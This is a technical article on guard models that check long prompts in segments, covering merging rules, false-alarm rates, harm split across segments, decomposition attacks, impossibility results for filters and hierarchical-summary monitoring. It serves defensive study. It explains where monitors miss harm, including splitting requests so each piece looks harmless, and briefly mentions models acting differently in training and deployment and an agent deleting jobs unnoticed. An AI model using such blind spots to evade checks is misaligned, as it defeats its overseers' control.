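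Fiction, journalism and teaching material pose the same problem, because a passage may be harmless only because of a title page or an introduction thousands of tokens earlier. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a guard trained on pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent or framing, with handwritten examples added to reduce false alarms on fiction. This kind of training teaches the guard to rely on framing, which it can't do if the cut removes that framing.

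One remedy is to check a flagged segment again along with its neighbours and the document's title. This takes little extra computation if the guard flags few segments. However, an attacker can write a reassuring title, and Cloudflare's experiment with comments claiming that code was safe suggests such claims sometimes work. It is safer to let the second check send a prompt to a human reviewer than to let it clear the prompt automatically.

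### Merging rules

The simplest merging rule is the any-segment rule, under which a prompt counts as unsafe if any of its segments does. Chen and colleagues use it, as do *LongPIBench* and *HaloGuard 1.0*. Comparing the highest segment score with a threshold gives the same verdict, and it also keeps a score the developer can use to rank prompts or change the threshold later.

Other rules combine evidence from several segments. The mean averages all the scores, and top-k averages only the k highest. A vote counts the segments above a threshold and requires a minimum number or share of them. Noisy-OR treats each score as the probability that its segment is harmful, and calculates the probability that at least one is, assuming that the segments are independent:

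prompt score = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The table applies these rules to three invented prompts of 196 segments. Any segment not mentioned in the column heading scores 0.01.

| Merging rule | One segment at 0.98 | Ten segments at 0.40 | All segments at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any segment at 0.5 or more | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
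| Vote (segments at 0.5 or more) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.86 |

The mean almost hides the segment that scored 0.98. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) describes how a few positive items can be lost in the mean, while one harmless item with a high score is enough to cause a false positive under the maximum. A vote that requires two segments would protect against that single error but miss harm confined to one segment. If the segments overlap by half, one short passage can also appear in two of them and supply both votes.

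Noisy-OR has a different problem on long prompts, where small errors in the segment scores accumulate. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) calls noisy-OR more principled than max pooling, which would be right if the scores were independent probabilities. But guard scores express confidence and may not match actual frequencies. If a guard gives ordinary text a score of 0.01 when the true chance of harm is one in a million, noisy-OR gives a clean prompt of 196 segments a score of 0.86. Noisy-OR needs scores that are well calibrated near zero, where developers are least likely to have checked them.

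Some rules suit harm spread across many segments. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) uses one called noisy-AND, whose output stays low until the average score passes a learned threshold and then rises steeply. This suits an image in which a drug has changed most of the cells. It would be a poor choice for a prompt with one harmful segment among 196.

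Averaging nearby scores before taking the maximum is a useful compromise, because it lowers an isolated high score but keeps a run of high scores high. Kramár and colleagues tested this on the scores of individual tokens, and it kept both misses and false alarms low on long prompts. They also found that their attention probe, which uses a softmax-weighted average, raised too many alarms on long inputs. Their MultiMax probe replaces the weighting with a plain maximum for each head when checking text, though not always during training.

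### Merging with a trained model

A learned merging rule uses a second model to combine the segments, and researchers on long-document classification have built several. In *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (2022), a language model converts each segment of fewer than 512 tokens into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The system adds information about each segment's position, passes the vectors through two more layers that can relate them to each other, and takes the maximum of each component across the segments. *An Exploration of Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Efficient Long Document Classification* (2022) also combines an encoder that works within segments with one that works across them, and explores several arrangements of the two.

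*Classifying Long Clinical Documents with Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) compares three kinds of trained merging with plain averaging of the vectors. Averaging can be reasonable when the label depends on the whole document. One baseline in *A General-Purpose Multilingual Document Encoder* (2023) sorts documents by topic, overlapping its segments by a third and averaging their vectors. Most parts of an article are about its topic, but the harm in a prompt may be in only a few parts, so success at topic classification is weak evidence that the same merge would work for safety.

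Whether the second model receives vectors or scores matters more than what type of model it is. A vector can preserve what a segment is about, while a risk score gives only the guard's confidence that the segment is harmful. Commercial guards typically return only scores or labels. A model trained on those can learn that ten moderate scores are suspicious, but it can't recover the names, requests or topics behind them. Training any learned merge also requires long prompts with reliable labels, including prompts whose harm is spread across segments if the merge is meant to detect such harm.

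### The multiple-instance assumption

*Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) describes a locksmith who wants to know what shape of key opens a supply room. The staff hand over whole key chains, each with a key that opens the door, but they don't say which key it is. The paper's aim is to predict which molecules bind to a target. A molecule can take many shapes, and an experiment shows whether it binds but not which shape was responsible.

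In the multiple-instance problem, an object has several instances and is positive if and only if at least one of them is positive. If the prompt is the object and its segments are the instances, this is the any-segment rule. The rule is therefore appropriate when every harmful prompt has a segment that is harmful by itself, and no harmless prompt does.

Distributed harm violates the first half of that condition. The second half is easy to overlook, but a harmless bundle that quotes a forbidden request violates it, because one segment looks harmful even though the whole prompt is not.

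The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) calls the original condition the standard assumption and contrasts it with collective assumptions, under which more than one instance determines the label. A system has to find many cars to recognise a traffic jam, and two kinds of evidence, such as sand and sea, to recognise a beach. A count or a sum can identify the traffic jam, but identifying the beach requires knowing which kind of evidence each part contains, and a single risk score per part does not provide that.

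The clinic's bundle is more like the beach example, and the next section examines what separate verdicts miss in such cases. *HaloGuard 1.0* claims that its overlapping segments also catch requests spread out so that each region looks safe, but it gives no measurements. If every segment passes the guard, the any-segment rule passes the whole prompt.

### How false alarms multiply

Suppose the guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent. The chance that it passes all 196 segments of a harmless prompt is 0.999 multiplied by itself 196 times, or about 82%. The prompt's false-positive rate is therefore about 18%. In general, for n segments with a false-positive rate of p each:

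rate per prompt = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To flag only 1% of harmless prompts, a guard can flag only about 0.005% of harmless segments, or one in roughly 19,500. Published rates for guards are usually far higher. The smaller version of HaloGuard averages a 4.3% false-positive rate on seven benchmarks. With its 4,096-token window and half overlap, a 100,000-token prompt has 48 segments, so if errors were independent at that rate, the guard would flag 88% of harmless prompts of that length. The rate should be lower on ordinary text, because safety benchmarks contain many deliberately difficult cases, but a benchmark rate still can't simply be applied to long prompts.

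Errors within a prompt are rarely independent, because its segments share a topic, a style and often an author. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) calls independence between the instances of an object a very limiting assumption that is irrelevant to many applications. For a guard model, correlation usually lowers the share of prompts with at least one false alarm, because the false alarms are concentrated in fewer prompts. If the guard wrongly flags 0.1% of segments, that share can range from 0.1%, if false alarms occur only in prompts where every segment is flagged, to 19.6%, if no prompt has more than one. Independent errors would give about 18%, which is close to the maximum.

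Given those upper and lower limits, a cautious way to set the rate for each segment is to divide the acceptable rate per prompt by the number of segments, here 1% by 196. This keeps the prompt's rate at or below 1% whatever the correlation, but it may set the threshold higher than necessary and so miss harm.

Correlation also changes who is affected by the errors. Suppose the guard makes no mistakes on 98% of long prompts, but wrongly flags 5% of segments in the other 2%, which are all crime novels. The average error rate is still 0.1% per segment. Only about 2% of prompts are wrongly flagged, rather than 18%, but they include almost every crime novel. A developer who looked only at the average would not notice that the service had become useless to crime novelists.

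Liu's study shows both patterns. He counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its harmless tool outputs, which is the any-segment rule applied to a task. AgentDojo has about 3.5 outputs per task in his data:

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Tasks blocked if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 12% |
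| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 74% |

The last column is approximate because it uses the formula above with the average number of outputs. ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 1 flagged similar shares of the same outputs, but Prompt Guard 1 blocked far fewer tasks, so its false alarms must have been concentrated in fewer tasks.

Chen and colleagues' figures for much longer texts depart even further from independence. With 64-word segments, the false-positive rate was 21.8% for texts of four segments. If errors were independent, that would imply a rate of about 6% per segment, and nearly every text of 512 segments would trigger a false alarm. The measured rate at that length was 75.5%. Correlation could explain the gap, but there are other possible reasons. The 75.5% is an average over six guards with different error rates, and most of each text was Wikipedia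 filler that several guards had already passed.

The most reliable way to set the threshold is therefore to use sample prompts instead of the formula. A developer can collect harmless long prompts like those the service receives, record the highest segment score in each, and choose the threshold that only 1% of those maxima exceed. The maxima reflect any correlation in the real text. This method takes at least several hundred prompts, since even 300 with no false alarms are only just enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. The developer needs a new threshold if the prompt length, window or stride changes. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that operators can change the stride without retraining the guard, but a threshold chosen for 196 segments will raise more false alarms with 390.

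### One strong signal or many weak ones

The maximum and the sum respond to different kinds of evidence. To compare them, a developer standardises the scores by subtracting the average score of harmless segments and dividing by their standard deviation. A standardised score of 5 is five standard deviations above the average for harmless text. We assume for now that the scores of harmless segments are independent and normally distributed.

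The sum of 196 such scores has a standard deviation of √196, or 14, so dividing it by 14 gives a z-score for the whole prompt. If one segment's score rises by 5, the z-score rises by only 5/14, or about 0.36, which is well within ordinary variation. The maximum shows the shift clearly, because the highest of 196 harmless scores is typically about 2.7.

Now suppose that all 196 segments are shifted by 0.3. No segment stands out, and the typical maximum moves only from about 2.7 to 3.0. But the shifts add up to 58.8, and dividing by 14 gives a z-score of 4.2. The table shows how often each rule would catch these prompts with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1% per prompt:

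| Rule | Threshold | One segment shifted by 5 | All segments shifted by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3.88 | 87% | 3% |
| Sum (as a z-score) | 2.33 | 2% | 97% |

A developer who wants both kinds of detection can run both rules and split the allowance for false alarms between them. If each rule is allowed 0.5%, the combined rate can't exceed 1%. The maximum would still catch 83% of the prompts with one strong segment, and the sum would catch 95% of those with many weak ones. Both rules use the same segment scores, so adding the second takes almost no extra computation.

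However, correlation badly weakens the sum. If every pair of harmless segments has a correlation of just 0.05, the standard deviation of the z-score rises from 1 to about 3.3, so a value of 4.2 is only 1.3 standard deviations above the harmless average. This is likely to matter in practice, because a harmless bundle of medical letters may raise every segment's privacy score slightly. That has the same effect on the sum as a weak harmful signal in every segment. Correlation usually reduces false alarms from the maximum but increases those from the sum. The developer should calibrate the sum, like the maximum, on whole harmless prompts, ideally from the same field.

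A prompt with a moderate number of moderately suspicious segments falls between these cases. Suppose ten segments score about 2.5 and the others average zero. The maximum is far below its threshold of 3.88, and the sum's z-score is 1.8, below its threshold of 2.33. Both rules miss the prompt, although ten segments scoring that high would be unusual in harmless text.

Statisticians have a test for such patterns. Higher criticism, which Donoho and Jin (2004) analysed in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, asks whether too many results are moderately extreme. For each segment, the developer finds the p-value, which here is the share of harmless segments that score at least as high. In a harmless prompt, about a fraction t of the segments should have p-values of t or less. The test compares that expected number with the number observed, N(t), and keeps the largest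 excess over a range of cut-offs:

HC = max over t of (N(t) − nt) / √(nt(1 − t))

At a cut-off of 0.01, a harmless prompt of 196 segments should have about two such segments, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The prompt in the example has ten, which is 5.8 standard deviations more than expected. Because the test tries many cut-offs, high values occur by chance more often than they would with a single cut-off. The threshold therefore again has to be set using harmless prompts.

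The formula also assumes that the segments are independent, but overlapping segments that share half their text will tend to be suspicious together. When the stride is half the window, a simple precaution is to calculate the statistic on every second segment. The remaining segments may still be correlated because they share a topic or author. The later review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites work on versions of the statistic for correlated noise, which would be a better starting point for a prompt whose segments all come from the same clinic.

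## What separate verdicts cannot detect

A better merging rule can't supply information that the segment scores lack. In the clinic's bundle, the note about letter 14 and the mailing list both correctly receive low scores. Other forms of distributed harm are easier to catch because overlapping segments, a sum or a longer window can recover the missing evidence. The right remedy depends on what evidence the checker needs.

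### Five kinds of distributed harm

The simplest kind of missed harm occurs when a cut divides one harmful passage. For example, one segment ends with "Send Anna's medical" and the next begins with "results to Ben." To detect the harm, the guard only needs to receive the whole passage at once.

The signs of harm can also be weak and spread across many segments. Suppose forty of the mailing instructions each ask for slightly more personal detail than the letter needs. One such instruction is ordinary carelessness, but forty suggest that someone is collecting data, and the checker has to consider them together to notice. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that guards that check a long prompt window by window can miss instructions spread thinly across it.

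The note and the mailing list are each harmless alone but harmful together. The checker cannot detect the breach by adding up separate verdicts, because it has to connect the two through the number 14.

An instruction elsewhere in the prompt can change what a segment means. Suppose the list gives Anna as the recipient of letter 14 and Ben as the recipient of letter 15, but an instruction near the start tells the assistant to use the name one row below each letter. Letter 14 then goes to Ben. A checker that reads the list without applying the instruction will wrongly conclude that letter 14 goes to Anna, so it must apply the instruction before it judges the list.

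Finally, the harmful content may not exist until the assistant combines the parts. Suppose the assistant has to write a letter to each patient explaining why the clinic has invited them for screening. Ben's record contains only a reason code. A table elsewhere in the prompt defines the code as "sibling tested positive", and a family list names Anna as his only sibling. The letter to Ben then reveals Anna's result, though no sentence in the prompt states it. A checker that sees only the prompt has to predict what the assistant will write. This case overlaps with joint meaning, since connecting two facts is also a small part of the assistant's work.

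| Kind of distributed harm | More overlap | A sum of scores | A longer window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage divided by a cut | Helps, up to the guaranteed length | Helps if both halves still look suspicious | Helps |
| Weak signs in many segments | No help | Helps if harmless prompts rarely reach the same total | May help, but adds filler along with the signs |
| Harmless parts, harmful joint meaning | Helps only if the parts are close together | No help | Helps if it covers every part and the guard connects them |
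| Meaning changed by an instruction elsewhere | Helps only if the instruction is close by | No help | Helps if it covers the instruction and the guard applies it |
| Content that appears only in the response | No help unless the parts are close together | No help | Helps only if the guard can predict the response |

A longer window would help the clinic only if it were very long. Even a window of 65,536 tokens with half overlap would miss the pair, because the note is near token 8,000 and the list entry is near token 71,000. The first segment ends before the list entry, and the second starts after the note.

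### The condition for joint meaning

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal condition for a decomposition attack, in which a user divides a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. For requests q₁ to qₖ and a harmful goal h:

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

The symbol ⊨ ("entails") means here that the requests are enough to accomplish the goal, and the crossed-out version means that they are not. So the requests together are enough to accomplish the harmful goal, but none is enough alone. The condition describes requests to an AI agent, but it can also be applied to segments of one prompt. In the clinic's case, the harmful goal h is "Ben receives Anna's results", and the two segments are the note and the list.

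The condition doesn't depend on a guard or its scores, so even a perfectly accurate guard would pass every part. This differs from dilution, where the guard misses something that is there to find. The condition doesn't require malice either, since someone at the clinic may have typed the wrong name by mistake.

It also doesn't fix the number of parts. The clinic's breach needs two parts, but the harmful tasks in the collection that Pramod and colleagues use have three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. It fits some kinds of distributed harm better than others. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion, but the instruction to use the name one row below cancels what the mailing list conveys by itself.

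### Two harmless pairings and two harmful ones

Four versions of the bundle show what merging can and can't do. They differ only in whether the note says letter 14 contains Anna's results or Ben's, and whether the list gives Anna or Ben as the recipient. The bundle is harmless when the note and the list name the same patient, but it discloses one patient's results to the other when the names differ.

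The note and the list entry are in separate segments, and the guard scores each segment alone. The note's score can therefore depend on the patient it names but not on the recipient, and the list's score can depend on the recipient but not on the contents. With some invented scores, the four versions look like this:

| Results in letter 14 | Recipient | Harmful? | Note's score | List's score | Sum | Maximum |
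|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | Anna | No | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Ben's | Ben | No | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Anna's | Ben | Yes | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ben's | Anna | Yes | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Catching both harmful versions with the sum requires a threshold of 0.35 or lower, which also flags Anna–Anna. With the maximum, it requires a threshold of 0.20 or lower, which flags all four.

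Different scores would not help. Call a merging rule monotone if raising a segment's score never lowers the prompt's score. The any-segment rule, the maximum, the mean, the sum, votes, top-k, noisy-OR and higher criticism are all monotone. Let f be any monotone rule, c the note's score and a the list's score, with a subscript for the person named. There are two cases:

1. The note scores at least as high for Anna as for Ben. Compare the two bundles addressed to Anna, which differ only in the note. Then f(c_Anna, a_Anna) ≥ f(c_Ben, a_Anna), so any threshold that flags the harmful Ben–Anna also flags the harmless Anna–Anna.
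2. The note scores higher for Ben. Compare the two bundles addressed to Ben. Then f(c_Ben, a_Ben) ≥ f(c_Anna, a_Ben), so any threshold that flags the harmful Anna–Ben also flags the harmless Ben–Ben.

One of the two cases must hold, so no monotone rule can flag both harmful pairings and pass both harmless ones. The same comparison applies to the recipient. If the note scores higher for Anna and the list scores higher for Ben, a monotone rule that catches both harmful pairings must also flag both harmless ones.

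Retraining the guard may change which harmless pairing it flags, but it will always flag one. If half of all correct bundles resemble that pairing, the guard flags half of them.

Overlapping segments complicate the proof slightly, because the note may appear in two of them. The proof still holds for the maximum, the sum, votes and noisy-OR, since each can first combine the scores of the segments containing the note into a single number. For monotone rules in general, the proof must also assume that changing the name in the note doesn't raise one of those segments' scores while lowering the other's. The same applies to the list.

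### What escapes the proof

A rule that isn't monotone can sort the four versions correctly. With the scores in the table, it could flag a bundle when either the note or the list scores high and the other scores low. But this works only because the note happens to score 0.30 with Anna's name and 0.20 with Ben's. The rule couldn't distinguish Anna from a third patient whose name also produced 0.30, and rewording the note could change every score. A merging model trained on scores may learn such a rule and do well on the names in its training data. It would also clear some prompts because one segment looked riskier, which would be hard to defend in an audit.

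Passing on facts is more promising. If the check on one segment returns "letter 14 contains Anna's results" and the check on another returns "letter 14 goes to Ben", a short program can match the letter numbers and compare the names. However, someone has to decide in advance which facts to keep, and if the checks keep the names but drop the letter numbers, the program can't match the results.

The proof also doesn't apply if one guard call includes both parts. A developer using a guard with a 512-token window could do this by cutting the prompt into 256-token segments and checking every pair. A 100,000-token prompt would have 391 segments and 76,245 pairs. Checking them one after another would take about 25 minutes at the speed Meta measured for the smaller Prompt Guard 2. To be sure that at most 1% of harmless prompts are flagged, the developer could allow a false alarm on only about one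 pair in 7.6 million. For harm in three parts, with 170-token segments, there are almost 34 million combinations to check.

Nobody would run such a check on every prompt, so a practical design has to select which segments to combine. For the clinic, segments that mention the same letter number are an obvious choice. When a prompt has no such numbers, it is harder to decide what to match on.

### When both parts only have to be present

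Some combinations are easier to detect because the harm depends on whether two parts are present, not on how they match. Suppose a bundle discloses Anna's results to Ben only if it contains both her results and an instruction to copy every letter to him. If each part adds 0.3 to the sum and nothing else adds anything, the total is 0 with neither part, 0.3 with one and 0.6 with both, so a threshold of 0.5 catches the harmful combination and no other.

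This doesn't contradict the proof. The harmful bundle here contains everything in the harmless ones and more, so its score can be the highest. In the four pairings, replacing one name with another turns a harmless version into a harmful one without adding anything.

The sum also causes false alarms, because it doesn't show which parts produced it. A bundle with two patients' results and no instruction to copy them also reaches 0.6. Suppose a harmless bundle has 196 segments, and each has an independent 1% chance of adding 0.3. About 58% of harmless bundles then contain at least two such segments and exceed the threshold. If the chance is 0.1%, the figure drops to 1.7%. The sum is therefore usable when each part is rare in ordinary text, which medical results are not in a clinic's post. The developer should measure how rare the parts are before relying on the sum.

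### Evidence from separate runs

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents whose guards approve each action separately. In its example, a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free but must not reveal why the user is busy. Suppose the calendar has the same free slots in two runs, but one busy slot is an ordinary meeting in the first and a confidential interview in the second. If the assistant offers different slots as a result, its offers depend on the secret. Yet each offer is legitimate by itself, since the user is free at that time.

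The policy is about pairs of runs, so no single run can violate it. A monitor that judges each run alone therefore can't catch a leak unless it also flags compliant runs. The letters proof leads to the same tradeoff. The scheduling leak is harder to detect than the clinic's breach, however, because even a monitor with the complete run can't detect it, whereas a checker that can read and connect everything in one prompt can detect the breach. Comparing runs gives only statistical evidence of a leak, because language models also vary their answers at random.

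Pandey and colleagues generated a minimal example of such a leak and had nine language models judge its actions one by one. The models approved almost all of the actions, and blocked them about as often as actions in a harmless control. The same models flagged the leak when they saw both runs together. Seeing the two runs side by side gave them a clue about what to look for, so they might do worse if they had to find the relevant pair among thousands of runs.

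Another of their tests is closer to the clinic's problem. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent broke the terms of a user's consent by combining permitted actions. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that considered the combination eliminated the breaches.

### Permitted parts and forbidden wholes

The limits described so far come from checking parts separately. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three theoretical arguments, each with different assumptions, about what a filter could fail to detect even if it received the whole text.

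The paper's argument about programs uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that had to block exactly the programs that behave harmfully would need such an algorithm. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and the paper concedes that it does not strictly apply to real computers.

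A second argument covers text of limited length. Its assumptions are that a model can rewrite its answer in any code the user specifies, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in any code the recipient can decode. Because the filter lacks information about which codes the user knows, any permitted text might stand for a forbidden one, so a consistent filter would have to permit everything or nothing. The argument proves less than it appears to, because although "hello" could stand for a whole manual under a suitable code, the user might need to have the manual already in order to decode it.

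Glukhov and colleagues' composition argument is the most relevant to segments. A user can request permitted pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into a forbidden whole, so the filter never has the context that would reveal the purpose. In a footnote, they credit Isaac Asimov with a similar idea, in which several robots each perform an apparently innocent act and together poison a human. They acknowledge that the argument's main limit is that the user has to know how the pieces fit together, and sometimes that knowledge is most of the secret. For example, a model that supplies the alphabet reveals nothing, even though any text can be assembled from its letters.

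A segmented checker is better placed than the filter in that argument because its operator already has the whole prompt, and the parts are separate only because a developer split it. When the pieces are spread across conversations, the operator may not be able to put them back together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the value of joint monitoring depends on how much of the shared history the monitor can access. If a user spreads requests over accounts that nobody can link, the monitor cannot check them together.

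In a later paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no verdict on each answer with a measure of how much a set of answers reveals. Let p be the questioner's confidence in the correct forbidden answer before the exchange, and p′ the confidence afterwards:

leakage = p′ × log(p′ / p)

Suppose a caller asks the clinic's assistant several innocent questions and becomes 90% sure of Anna's diagnosis, up from 10%. With natural logarithms, the leakage is about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is the same ninefold increase, but the leakage is about 0.02 because the caller is still very unsure of the diagnosis. The measure suits distributed harm because it applies to all the answers together. But an operator would need to estimate what the caller believed beforehand.

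The paper also proves that limiting leakage makes a model less useful. One of its defences withholds answers at random, with a probability that depends on how much they could reveal in the worst case. Honest users lose answers too, and Anna herself may well be the one calling about her appointment.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter with less computing power than the model behind it. They use time-lock puzzles, which let an author lock a message quickly but take a long computation to open. If such puzzles exist and harmless prompts are varied enough, at least one model can be given harmful prompts that no much faster filter can distinguish from harmless ones, because only the model has time to uncover the hidden request.

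The proof uses a model built for the purpose. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue that one counterexample is enough, because a filter imposed from outside should work for every model. They add that existing models sometimes behave differently in training and in deployment, but this is only loosely related to solving hidden puzzles. Ordinary filter errors are probably the more pressing problem. In their tests on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, with no encryption added, Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma let 79% through.

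The theorem depends on the filter being able to do much less computation than the model. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) identifies this gap as a central structural assumption. The assumption is realistic for the small filters in common use, but the theorem does not cover a filter that can do as much computation as the model.

A companion theorem covers filters that check the response along with the prompt, and it holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. But it assumes a measure of harm that neither the filter nor the model can consult, and that may take far longer to compute than either has. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the constructed model and the measure of harm communicate through a channel that the filter can't read. If the harm were computable, the computation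 would serve as the filter. The paper also proves that a secure filter and a secure model can form a secure combination. This doesn't refute the theorem, because it assumes that a secure filter exists. The filter it uses is also about as complex as the model. The two sides seem to agree that a filter that uses little compute is the weak point.

The 2025 preprint also drew the broader conclusion that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. It criticised a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use a "Scientist AI", which explains the world but pursues no goals, as a guardrail for AI agents. Ball and colleagues asked why anyone would run the untrusted agent at all if the guardrail has to be as intelligent. A supporter of the proposal could reply that a system that only makes judgments may be easier to trust than one that acts. The abstract of the conference version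 omits the claim about intelligence and judgment, and limits its results on prompts to cases where the filter has less computing power.

### Where exact enforcement is possible

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state the undecidability results more precisely in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about dangerous programs and adds that no finite blacklist can block all of them.

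Amer and colleagues note that a model with a length limit has only finitely many forbidden outputs, so an exact guard exists in principle, although there may be no practical way to build it. Their theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, since a guard can be wrong about infinitely many texts that nobody ever writes. Their analysis does not cover harm composed from several permitted outputs.

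They also show that exact enforcement is possible when the policy forbids specified actions and a monitor can observe and stop every action. If the clinic's mailing software stores a patient number with each letter, it can compare that number with the recipient's before printing the envelope, without a guard reading any text. This check would stop Anna–Ben and Ben–Anna and pass the other two pairings, even if an instruction elsewhere had changed the mailing list. But it would not stop the screening letter, which goes to the right patient and reveals Anna's result inside.

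## Summarising the segments and judging the summaries

In hierarchical analysis, a language model condenses each segment into a short written record, and a further check judges all the records together. Unlike a risk score, a record can include the names and letter numbers that connect the note to the mailing list. The clinic's bundle has 196 segments when cut without overlap, so it needs 196 calls to write the records and one to judge them.

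### The cost of checking every combination

Checking every combination of segments would make summaries unnecessary. A 100,000-token prompt split into full 512-token segments, rather than the half-length ones in the previous section, has 19,110 pairs. To check them all, the guard would need a 1,024-token window and would process almost 20 million tokens. Detecting harm split across three parts would require checking 1,235,780 triples, with a 1,536-token window and about 1.9 billion tokens to process. For seven parts, the median in Pramod and colleagues' harmful tasks, there are about two trillion combinations.

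Suppose that each record averages 100 tokens. Hierarchical analysis reads the 100,000 tokens of the prompt, writes 19,600 tokens of records and then reads those records. The total is about 140,000 tokens, plus the instructions for each call, and it is the same whether the harm has two parts or seven. The final check also creates only one opportunity for a false alarm, compared with 19,110 when every pair of segments is checked.

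These totals make the method look slightly faster than it is, because a language model takes longer to write a token than to read one. A classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 can't write records, so the developer needs a general language model for that step. The final check needs a context window of about 20,000 tokens.

### Anthropic's monitoring of computer use

The main published example comes from Anthropic, which in October 2024 released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company looks for misuse of this feature. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. One click looks the same in both cases, so the evidence is in the pattern across many requests.

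The system works as follows:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which can contain up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. The summary has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used.
2. The system puts hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a single context.
3. A model writes a report on the user's activity as a whole. The report breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines what people review.
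4. A reviewer reads the report. If it points to a possible violation, the reviewer goes on to the cited prompts and a random sample of others.

Each piece in this system is a whole interaction, made up of a prompt and the model's response, rather than a slice of one prompt. The clinic's entire bundle would be a single piece, and a summary of a few hundred tokens would have to keep both the note and the mailing list. The summarising model does at least read the two together, and could notice the breach itself. If it doesn't, the later steps can't recover the pairing from a summary that omits it.

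Anthropic gives the model examples of harmful behaviour at each level, but also tells it to report obvious harm that the examples don't cover. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the examples didn't include. A classifier trained on a fixed set of harms might have missed them.

The reviews happen afterwards and can lead to a warning or a ban. The clinic can't recall a letter it has posted, so it would have to hold its post until the check was finished.

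### What the ratings measured

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of individual interactions with the originals, which came from real users and from internal tests that imitated misuse. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Both figures include summaries with minor faults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries, so newer models may do better.

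Sumers and colleagues don't report recall on distributed harm, and neither figure measures it. A high completeness rating doesn't imply high recall either, because a rater who compares one summary with one original can't tell which details will matter in combination with another piece. Someone rating a summary of the clinic's note could reasonably call it complete even if it left out the number 14, which looks like a clerical detail until the rater has also read the mailing list.

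The team calculated precision and recall for the reports on whole users but did not publish the numbers. Those numbers could also be too favourable, because reviewers read the report first and opened the original prompts only if the report suggested a violation. A harm that the report omitted was therefore unlikely to be counted.

### Later evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic has since used the method more widely. Its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) lists the method among the techniques that helped investigators find and ban the accounts in its case studies, one of which involves political influence networks. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists finding harmful cyber activity as another use. The case studies show that the method finds some real misuse, but they can't show how many cases it missed.

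The closest thing to a recall figure comes from Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents that its own staff use. In its April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a two-stage check. Monitoring models first flag suspicious exchanges. A second stage discards 95% of the flags and uses hierarchical summarisation to give a researcher about 30 transcript summaries a week. Anthropic tested this by adding five transcripts from an internal attack exercise to a day of traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. With five cases, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

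The second stage also missed two real incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. The company regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

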